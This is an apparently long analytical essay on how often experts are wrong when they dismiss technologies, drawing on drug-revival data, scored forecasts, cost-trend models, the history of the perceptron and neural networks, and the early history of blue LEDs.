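Drug development is a closer comparison, because companies spend a lot of money on a drug before giving up on it, and regulatory approval is a clear measure of success. Companies often develop drugs in partnership, and sometimes one partner pulls out. Citeline's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs* examines a database of such deals. About half of the drugs stayed in development after the partnership ended, and nearly two-thirds of those advanced by at least one stage of testing. Regulators eventually approved about 14% of all the drugs, or about 28% of those that stayed in development if every approved drug was in that group.

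The 14% figure is no lower than the commonly quoted approval rate for all drugs that enter clinical trials, which is about one in ten. The comparison is rough because some of the drugs in Citeline's data may have been well into testing when the partner left, which would improve their chances. Still, it gives no sign that losing a partner nearly eliminates a drug's chances.

However, partners often leave for reasons other than the drug's safety or effectiveness. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of why companies abandon promising drugs, found that the leading reasons include company mergers, doubts about the market, and drugs not working well enough. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* examined 92 drugs for heart, kidney and metabolic disease that companies dropped between 2011 and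 2022. It found no stated reason for 52 of them, and companies cited safety or the drug's failure to work for only 21. So if these drugs are typical, the 14% includes many that no expert had judged hopeless.

It also includes drugs that never stalled, because the remaining partner carried on. Both problems make 14% too high as a revival rate for drugs that everyone had given up on. However, some drugs still in testing when the study ended may have won approval later, which would raise the rate.

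A better study would start with drugs that every developer had dropped, and count how many were resumed and how many of those succeeded. No such count seems to exist. Existing lists of successes have the same selection bias as the famous failed predictions. They also tend to feature drugs that succeeded in a different use, which doesn't show that skeptics were wrong about the original one. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* includes zidovudine, which failed as a cancer drug and was approved to treat HIV in 1987, and thalidomide, which came off the market in 1961 and returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy.

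Regulators' records show how a better study might collect its cases. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined all 2,475 eligible applications from a fixed period and found that the agency had refused 98 (4%). In July 2019, a year and a half after the period ended, the researchers checked what had become of the applications. A refusal isn't an expert dismissal, because it is a judgement on the application and not on whether the drug could ever work. But the same procedure would work for dismissals, with a much longer wait before the final check.

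The rates below have different denominators and different standards of success, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Source | Group | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| The Economist | Technologies that fell into Gartner's trough | Rose again | about 40% |
| The Economist | Breakthrough technologies, including those that never fell | Went through the whole hype cycle | perhaps 20% |
| Citeline | Drugs that lost a development partner | Stayed in development | about 50% |
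| Citeline | Drugs that lost a development partner | Won approval | about 14% |
| *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* | Neglected medical papers | Became heavily cited later | about 0.1% |
| Glänzel and Garfield | All papers indexed in 1980 | Rarely cited at first, then heavily cited | 0.013% |
| Van Raan | All papers published in a given year | Met his thresholds for sleep and waking | about 0.01% |

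## How accurate are experts when they say something will not happen?

Recovery rates show what became of technologies, regardless of what experts said about them. Scored forecasts measure expert judgement more directly, because researchers check old predictions against events. But most of these studies score predictions that something will happen, so they mainly measure over-optimism. For example, Kahn and Wiener listed human hibernation among the innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Anyone who doubted that prediction was right, but this one case doesn't show how often people who doubt new technologies are right.

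### Predictions that something will happen

Kahn and Wiener apparently expected far more of their 100 forecasts to come true than the 45% that Albright's panel judged accurate. They wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. That wording is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between about 17% and 83%. If they considered everything on the main list likelier than that, they gave each item more than an 83% chance.

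Albright's panel graded only the first list. Grading the second would have been a weak test of how well the two men could judge what was unlikely, because almost any success rate fits a range as wide as 17% to 83%.

Accuracy varied widely by field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. A critic who had answered "not by 2000" to all 100 forecasts would have been right 55–60% of the time overall, but only about 20% of the time on computers and communication. Albright suspected that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Real critics should do better than this, because they presumably choose to dismiss the less promising technologies.

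Kott and Perconti found a similar split in the 81 military forecasts they assessed. The average grade was 0.87 for sensors, networks and other information technology, but 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if enough progress is made" became an unconditional prediction. This probably made the forecasters look more over-optimistic than they were.

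The evidence on whether accuracy falls at longer horizons is less consistent. Fye and colleagues' 14% success rate was for technology forecasts of more than ten years, compared with 38–39% at shorter horizons. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents and found no such drop. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The forecasts also covered subjects such as population and the economy, but the rate for technology alone was 37%, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the disagreement. The rule is more lenient on long forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

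In Mullins's data, only 10 of 61 forecasts obtained by asking experts succeeded, compared with 38 of 80 that extended numerical trends. Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but the data don't support this for experts. Their success rate was 17% after Mullins removed extreme errors. Mullins's test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single study, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at the RAND Corporation in 1964, so the results may reflect that exercise more than experts in general.

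Of the 58 RAND expert forecasts left after Mullins removed the extreme errors, only 19 had come true. Those 19 events arrived about six years earlier than predicted, on average. So the experts expected too many things to happen, but were too cautious about the dates of those that did. An expert who says "not before 1990" could therefore be wrong even in a field where most predictions are too hopeful.

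Some developments that seem to have come earlier than predicted may not have. The RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they had misunderstood such forecasts. Excluding errors of more than 23 years removes cases as extreme as the bazooka, but milder ones may remain.

Across all the methods, Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But this comparison needs the date of each event, so it leaves out events that never happened. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts had come true. Counting the rest would make over-optimism the more common error, at least for technology.

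### Predictions that something will not happen

The largest body of evidence on negative forecasts comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from experts on politics and economics over 20 years. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that 15% of the events these experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* says that there were 284 experts and that about 27% of their "sure things" also turned out wrong.

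Experts who called outcomes "impossible" and were wrong 15% of the time were overconfident, but their judgements were still informative. The questions in *Expert Political Judgment* included whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. If every question had three possible outcomes, an outcome picked at random would happen a third of the time. The outcomes that experts ruled out happened less than half as often as that.

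Tetlock's 15% figure doesn't transfer directly to technology. Someone who knows nothing about a stalled technology would give it much less than a one-in-three chance of succeeding within five years, so an equally skilled expert who dismissed it should be wrong less than 15% of the time. Some technical dismissals also rest on physical laws, which are firmer than any evidence political experts have. But most of Tetlock's questions covered five years or less, while people who call a technology a dead end often set no time limit, which leaves more time for them to be proved wrong. It seems safer to conclude only that when experts say "impossible", the true probability is often well above zero, without assuming the error is the same size as in Tetlock's study.

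Popular accounts make Tetlock's experts sound worse than he does. Epstein calls them "horrific forecasters", and the review repeats the comparison with a chimp throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reply that the original study did not show that experts were no better than the chimp. It did find that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that everyone was less accurate about events further in the future.

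The same paper follows some of Tetlock's forecasts for 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The samples were small and the forecasters were rushed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that expertise can improve long-range forecasts on some subjects.

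Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose rare events, with a rate of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. Someone who answered "no change" every time would have been right at least three times in four without knowing anything. A good record of negative predictions may show only that the events were rare. To find out whether experts can tell which technologies will fail, a study would have to compare their dismissals with a rule that dismisses everything.

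The paper also explains that people tend to underestimate how fast a small annual risk adds up over long periods. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual chance therefore becomes 63% over a century. As an invented example, suppose a stalled technology has a 2% chance of a breakthrough each year. An expert who says it won't happen in the next five years has a 90% chance of being right, but only a 55% chance if the prediction covers thirty years. The real annual chance might shrink as researchers leave the field, or jump when a new material appears, but confidence about the next five years is still a poor reason to say "never".

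Few forecasts that something will not happen in technology or medicine have been scored for accuracy. The best-designed study is by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), as summarised by Kott and Perconti. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. The summary doesn't state how many of the five errors were negative predictions, so between none and five of those nine were wrong, a rate of 0% to 56%. An even split would mean two or three. Even the exact rate would be only a rough guide, because it would be based on nine predictions.

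Kott and Perconti's list includes five negative forecasts, all by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected that by 2020 the battlefield would have no laser weapons, electromagnetic guns or battery-driven vehicles, tanks would be no lighter, and military networks would be unable to distribute imagery. Kott and Perconti don't publish separate grades for these forecasts but include them in the overall average, where a correct negative forecast counts the same as a correct positive one.

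Negative forecasts are also hard to score because they can fail early but can't be fully confirmed until the period they cover ends. The roboticist Rodney Brooks ran into this when he published dated predictions and began grading them. He predicted that some things would happen "no earlier than" a given year and others "not in my lifetime". In an early update he reported no errors, and joked that his record could only get worse. Any recent set of dismissals will look similarly accurate because they have had little time to fail.

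### Predictions that something will stay too expensive

Cost forecasts avoid much of this trouble. An expert who says solar power will still be expensive in ten years is making a negative prediction, and anyone can compare it with the actual price. Researchers can also compare it with a forecast that uses no expert opinion.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe a simple trend model that produces such forecasts. It works with the logarithm of a technology's cost, because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year then becomes a straight line. The model treats each year's change as a steady drift plus a random shock:

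*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the drift, which is negative if the cost is falling, and *n*ₜ is that year's shock. The estimate of μ is the average of the past yearly changes in *y*ₜ, and the forecast is the latest *y*ₜ plus this estimate times the number of years ahead.

The forecast gets less certain further into the future because shocks accumulate, with each year starting from where the last one ended, and because any error in the estimated drift repeats every year. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the drift is estimated from *m* past changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*). The τ term comes from the new shocks and the τ²/*m* term from the error in the drift.

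Suppose a device costs $100 and has been getting about 10% cheaper each year for fifteen years, with *K* equal to 0.1. The model's central forecast for the cost in ten years is about $35, with a 90% chance of a cost between roughly $18 and $68. An expert who insists that it will stay above $80 is in effect predicting that the trend will break.

To find out how often trends break, Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast past costs for 53 technologies, hiding the data that came after each forecast date. Trends did break, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. From the pooled errors, they estimated a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already tested six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The best forecasts came from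 Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

Jing Meng and colleagues tested experts against models like these in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). For six energy technologies, they compared experts' cost estimates, and trend forecasts made from the data available in earlier years, with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research institute involved in the work.

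Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases. The experts also gave ranges that were too narrow, ruling out costs that were reached within ten years. Meng and colleagues warn against generalising, because there were only six cases and the same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector. The six may amount to only two or three independent cases.

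*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) compares surveys of wind specialists from 2015 and 2020. Costs fell so much faster than the 2015 group had predicted that the 2020 group's cost forecast for 2050 was 50% lower than the earlier one.

Social pressure might explain some of this caution. Gambhir, a researcher quoted by Quartz, says that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. He also warns that prices could reach a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became scarce. Quartz reports that the adoption of renewable energy had lagged behind forecasts even where costs were lower than forecast, so doubts about adoption could be right even when doubts about cost were wrong.

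Experts have, by contrast, been too optimistic about nuclear power. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. The cost of nuclear electricity generally rose two- or threefold while solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper. One likely reason is that factories make solar panels in huge numbers, while builders put up reactors a few at a time. Meng and colleagues' trend models also forecast lower costs in 2030 for technologies made of small repeated units.

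Trend models are seriously limited for judging dismissals because they need a history of costs, which a technology that never reached the market may not have. The databases also include only technologies that somebody managed to produce and price, so they leave out many failures. A trend can be evidence against the claim that something will always be too expensive, but it is little help in judging whether an unproven idea will work.

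For new technologies, it may help to ask experts about the design rather than the future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* says that experts are poor at estimating future costs directly, especially for new technologies, but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. It describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues turned such ratings into cost forecasts, based on how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. Those costs were already known, so this was an easier test than a real forecast.

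### Which way the errors run

Experts are too hopeful about some technologies and too doubtful about others, and this seems to depend on whether the technology is already improving steadily. Predictions about computing have mostly come true, and the costs of solar and wind power have fallen faster than specialists expected. There is reason to be fairly sceptical of an expert who says that one of these technologies is about to stop improving. The record is mixed for other technologies. At least half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed in every field except computers and communication, and forecasters badly underestimated the cost of nuclear power. But most of the military forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles proved at least partly right, so doubting every forecast outside computing would not have been reliable.

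Over about five years, "it won't happen" is usually a safe prediction for an unproven technology, because few such technologies succeed that quickly. Over thirty years it is much riskier. The low success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts doesn't clearly favour the doubters, because the failures include events that came earlier than predicted as well as those that came late or never. For the things that did arrive, the RAND experts' predicted dates were six years too late on average. A confidently predicted date is therefore weaker evidence than a confident explanation of why the technology can't work.

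A stalled technology usually has no steady improvement to weigh against an expert's doubts. But it may depend on something else that is still improving, such as the price of computing. That is then the trend to watch, and a specialist who looks only at the stalled technology could easily miss it.

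## Why were neural networks written off, and what brought them back?

People who warn against writing off an approach to artificial intelligence most often cite neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers took up the idea eagerly around 1960 and had mostly abandoned it by 1970. Interest returned in the late 1980s, faded again in the 1990s, and came back much more strongly after 2012. Almost every leading AI system is now a neural network.

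Several leading researchers had left neural networks before the publication of *Perceptrons* (1969), the book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT that is usually blamed for the field's first collapse. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, for example, says that their critique "triggered the first AI winter", a long slump in research and funding. The book's theorems are still correct, but it also contains a guess that turned out to be wrong.

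### How a perceptron works

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network, to the press in 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the machine that followed, the Mark 1. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid and 512 "association units", each of which took signals from at most 40 sensors. Each of its eight output units multiplied the signals from the association units by numbers called weights, added the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold.

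The perceptron learned only by adjusting its weights. When it gave a wrong answer, it changed them to make the right answer more likely, while the wiring between the sensors and the association units stayed the same. Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if any set of weights can do a task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

At the press launch, a computer simulating a perceptron correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy, which was funding the work, expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". But the perceptron could not have told squares from triangles if both were placed at random, because it compared images by how much they overlapped, not by their shape.

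The simplest task that defeats a single layer of weights is "exclusive or", or XOR. It has two inputs, and the answer should be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit multiplies the first input by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, and answers 1 only if the total is greater than a threshold θ. Each of the four possible input pairs then sets a condition:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
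|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ θ |

If *a* and *b* are both greater than θ, then *a* + *b* is greater than 2θ. The top row requires that θ not be negative, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and *a* + *b* must be greater than θ. But the bottom row requires that *a* + *b* not be greater than θ. No weights can meet all four conditions, so no amount of training will help.

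Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its signal has a weight of −2. If *a* and *b* are 1 and θ is 0.5, a single active input gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold, while two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below it.

Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate them and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had found a general way to train the units in the middle layers.

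### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

A perceptron can do any task if one of its association units takes signals from every point in the picture, because that unit could do the task itself. Minsky and Papert therefore studied perceptrons in which each association unit receives signals from only a small part of the picture. They thought parallel computing was interesting only if it combined many simple, local pieces of evidence.

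Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even unless at least one of its association units takes signals from every point, however large the picture is. This problem is called parity, and with two points it is the same as XOR.

They also proved that local units cannot compute connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. On a 100-by-100 grid, some units would have to cover many hundreds of points, and that number grows with the grid.

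If each unit covers only a small patch, the proof needs just four figures. The first is a long figure in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends separates them again. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total, regardless of the other end. To classify the first three figures correctly, the total must start below the threshold and rise above it after either change. Making both changes raises the total further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the XOR problem again, with the two ends as the inputs.

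Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, which was Rosenblatt's main interest, but a weaker one of it as a useful machine, because Minsky and Papert showed that ordinary computer programs could do both tasks easily.

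The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about whether more layers would help. Rosenblatt had listed fifteen unsolved problems in his own 1962 book, and he counted separating a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had treated "a temporary handhold" as the finished structure.

The theorems do not cover networks with several layers of learned weights. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such networks. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about one kind of network with a hidden layer, but that they believed it could do little more than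 a simple perceptron. Though hedged, this was an expert dismissal, and it specified no time frame.

Minsky and Papert also had a stake in the outcome. Papert later admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", partly because money was going to what he saw as misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use. That is a reason to treat their guess with more caution, though it doesn't affect their proofs.

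### Did the book kill the field?

Two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks by about 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Their method for training a single layer was working very well in radio antennas, so they moved to antenna work. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute was running out of money and ideas. It hired one of Minsky's students and turned to symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

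Minsky's arguments could have done damage before the book appeared, because he had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s and had published some in 1961. He had also consulted for Rosen's group. Olazaran thinks the criticism contributed to the crisis and that the book was only the final push.

The researchers who left said they did so for a simpler reason, because they couldn't train more than one layer. Olazaran interviewed them more than twenty years later, when neural networks were fashionable again, so their memories might be unreliable. But Nils Nilsson, a member of Rosen's group, had already written in a 1965 book that nobody knew an efficient way to train several layers. The technical failure was real and probably mattered more than Minsky's arguments.

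Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said the office's grants at the time were around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the military agency that Technology's Stories calls the primary funder of AI research in this period, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

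Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell University, however, said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that military research must have direct military relevance. O'Brien was speaking at a memorial, and the sum may have included Rosenblatt's research on memory in rats. Neither man blamed the book. The field lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

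The book probably did more to keep new people out. Minsky said in 1981 that it had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that he and Papert had been so thorough that they "didn't leave anything for students to do". Many AI researchers also thought its theorems about the limits of single-layer networks applied to every kind of neural network. Papert thought the field had appropriated the book in this way. In *One AI or Many?*, he calls his part in the standard history a role in "a romantic story".

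*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority. That is plausible, because the theorems alone don't justify the reading. But neural networks might not have flourished even with more support. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

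People often blame two government reports for the same collapse. Muehlhauser (2016) summarises historians' accounts of them in a review of past AI forecasts. In 1966 the American committee ALPAC found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

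Neither report was the reason researchers gave up on neural networks. The ALPAC report was about machine translation, and by the time it appeared, Widrow's and Rosen's groups had been struggling for some time. Lighthill's report came two years after Rosenblatt's death, and the cuts that followed it fell largely on symbolic AI, the approach that had displaced neural networks.

### How pessimistic were AI researchers?

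After *Perceptrons*, many researchers remained hopeful about AI as a whole. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In it, 27% said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer, so more than half expected it by 2022. The question didn't specify an approach, so someone who thought neural networks were hopeless could still expect symbolic AI to succeed.

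The mood had changed by the mid-1970s, but researchers mostly stopped making predictions instead of making gloomy ones. In a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI. All three were based on comparing trends in computer power with estimates of the brain's power. The collection is incomplete, and researchers who made no forecasts weren't necessarily dismissing AI, but the small number suggests that most researchers had become wary of the subject.

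AI funding didn't go through one long winter either. Nilsson, who later wrote a history of AI, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", largely because of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn colleagues what might happen if they promised too much. Applying the phrase to the 1970s as evidence that experts had declared AI impossible overstates how pessimistic they were.

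### Training hidden layers

Neural networks came back when researchers found a practical way to train hidden units. Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units had been either on or off, so a tiny change to a weight in the middle of the network usually didn't change the answer. That made it hard to work out which weights had caused a mistake.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could solve this problem. It uses units whose output rises smoothly as their input rises, so that a small change in any weight has a small, calculable effect on the error. The network first processes an example, and the computer measures the error *E* in its answer. The computer then works backwards, calculating how much each unit contributed. For a hidden unit with output *h*, the formula is

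∂*E*/∂*h* = Σₖ *w*ₖ ∂*E*/∂*z*ₖ

where *z*ₖ is the total input to unit *k* in the next layer and *w*ₖ is the weight on the connection to it. In other words, the effect of a hidden unit on the error is the sum of its effects through all the units it feeds. Once the computer has these figures, it can move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and then repeat the process with more examples.

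When Minsky and Papert wrote about the lack of a training method, part of the answer was already available in another field. Henry Kelley had used a method similar to backpropagation to plan flight paths in 1960, and Seppo Linnainmaa described a general version in 1970.

Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about networks with more layers had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert disagreed. In the 1988 edition of their book, they wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969 and predicted that networks trained this way would not scale up to large problems. They expected training to be very slow and to get stuck in local minima, where any small change to the weights makes the network perform worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

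### The second slump and the 2012 result

For about two decades this second dismissal looked sound. Fix (2024) says in the lecture slides *Deep learning* that networks with many layers proved hard to train, except for convolutional networks, which save effort by searching for the same small patterns in every part of an image. In the 1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Bottou (2017) says in the *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons* that neural network research "died again". That is a little strong, because a few groups carried on, and in 2006 researchers found that deep networks were much easier to train in stages.

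Minsky and Papert's worry about local minima was reasonable but unproven, and experiments eventually overturned it. Even in 2023, a researcher called it "surprising", on a notebook page titled *neural nets*, that such a simple method of adjusting weights works so well.

The decisive test was a 2012 contest to identify the objects in photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, which counted as an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet, a convolutional neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which used other methods, had 26.2%.

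AlexNet needed several things that Rosenblatt had lacked. Each was a missing complement, a separate input that a technology needs to work well. Backpropagation, which arrived first, made it possible to train hidden layers, but the slump of the 1990s suggests that it was not enough on its own.

Neural networks also needed more labelled data. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. With far fewer examples, a network that size could have memorised them without learning to classify new ones. Collecting so many images would have been impractical before the internet.

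The last factor was cheap computing. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, can do many multiplications at once, and training a network consists mostly of multiplications. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two of these chips in less than a week. Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron on an IBM 704, and Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster. Special hardware would not have closed the gap in the 1960s. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that boards built to run neural networks would have been unavoidably expensive, because such networks need so many circuits working in parallel.

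The data and chips that revived neural networks came from the internet and video games, which developed independently of neural network research, so a specialist in 1969 could hardly have predicted them. The falling price of computing was easier to predict. Muehlhauser found three forecasts of human-level AI from the quiet years, when few other experts would name a date, and all three were based on that falling price.

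### Scoring the dismissal

Minsky and Papert's theorems are still correct, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of learned weights on top of local units, whereas modern networks have many learned layers.

The critics' low opinion of the perceptrons of 1969 was also fair. Widrow's single-layer method proved valuable in antennas and telephone lines, but no machine of Rosenblatt's original design ever learned to see in any general sense. A funder who refused to pay for a bigger one in 1969 would have had no reason to regret it for at least 17 years, until backpropagation caught on, and perhaps for 40.

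Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be sterile, and they were wrong. The experiments of 1986 were enough to refute a claim that multilayer networks could not usefully learn. If the test is regular use on hard problems such as vision, the guess was not refuted until after 2012. Someone scoring it in 1985 would have called it correct, and someone scoring it in 2000 could have argued either way. Because Minsky and Papert gave no date, the late success still counts against them. They presented the claim as a guess but gave no probability, so nobody can say how large their mistake was.

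Rosenblatt's predictions turned out better than his critics expected. In 1958 he said that later perceptrons would recognise people, read handwriting and translate speech between languages. Neural networks now do all three, though it took half a century or more.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the timing better than either side. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the attempt to imitate the brain's neurons important work "with a long-range future". But he expected no spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in understanding the brain, and the revival began 23 years later.

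## What revived other technologies that experts had given up on?

Neural networks revived once researchers had a training method, enough data and cheap chips. Blue light-emitting diodes, messenger RNA medicines, gene therapy and drugs against the cancer protein KRAS also recovered after many experts had lost hope in them. These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can show how revivals happen but not how often. People who retell such stories also tend to exaggerate how harsh the critics were and how alone the inventor was. Evidence from the time, such as closed programmes, refused grants and review articles, helps to check these accounts.

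### Blue light-emitting diodes

A light-emitting diode, or LED, is a semiconductor that glows when a current passes through it. An efficient one has an "n-type" layer with spare electrons and a "p-type" layer with holes, places where an electron is missing. Electrons give off light when they drop into the holes, and the amount of energy they lose determines the colour. Several manufacturers were making red and green LEDs by the late 1960s. Blue light needs a larger energy drop, which gallium nitride could provide, but nobody could grow good crystals of it or make it p-type.

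Researchers at Philips considered gallium nitride in the late 1950s but could produce only a powder, so they switched to another material, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014). James Tietjen, a chemist at the American electronics company RCA, wanted blue LEDs for a flat colour television, and in November 1968 his trainee Herbert Maruska grew the first single crystals of gallium nitride. Maruska then tried to make the material p-type by adding zinc, magnesium, cadmium and mercury, but none of them worked. The group instead built LEDs with a simpler design that needed no p-type layer, but they were too dim to sell.

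RCA closed the project in 1974 and laid Maruska off (Lécuyer and Ueyama 2013, *The Logics of Materials Innovation*). Bell Labs, Philips, Hitachi and Toshiba left the field at around the same time, and specialists increasingly agreed that the material was intractable. But not all of these companies gave up for technical reasons. RCA was losing television sales to Japanese firms, and *How America Lighted the Way for a Japanese Nobel* (Gross 2014) emphasises the budget cuts that followed RCA's withdrawal from the computer business.

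At least one leading specialist had not given up on gallium nitride. Jacques Pankove, a physicist in the RCA group, wrote in a 1973 review that "much remains to be done" and set two main goals: growing single crystals without internal strain and making the material strongly p-type. Progress on both later revived the material.

Isamu Akasaki, a physicist at the Japanese company Matsushita, took up gallium nitride as others were abandoning it. With government grants, his group developed a better version of RCA's simpler LED. Matsushita made about 10,000 of them in a trial run but never sold them because too many were faulty. In 1978 Akasaki noticed tiny, high-quality crystals inside larger, poor ones, which convinced him that good gallium nitride was possible. After he moved to Nagoya University in 1981, no government agency would fund work on the material, so he diverted money from grants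 he had received to study other semiconductors. This is the clearest refusal of support in the four cases, though Lécuyer and Ueyama rely largely on Akasaki's own account of it.

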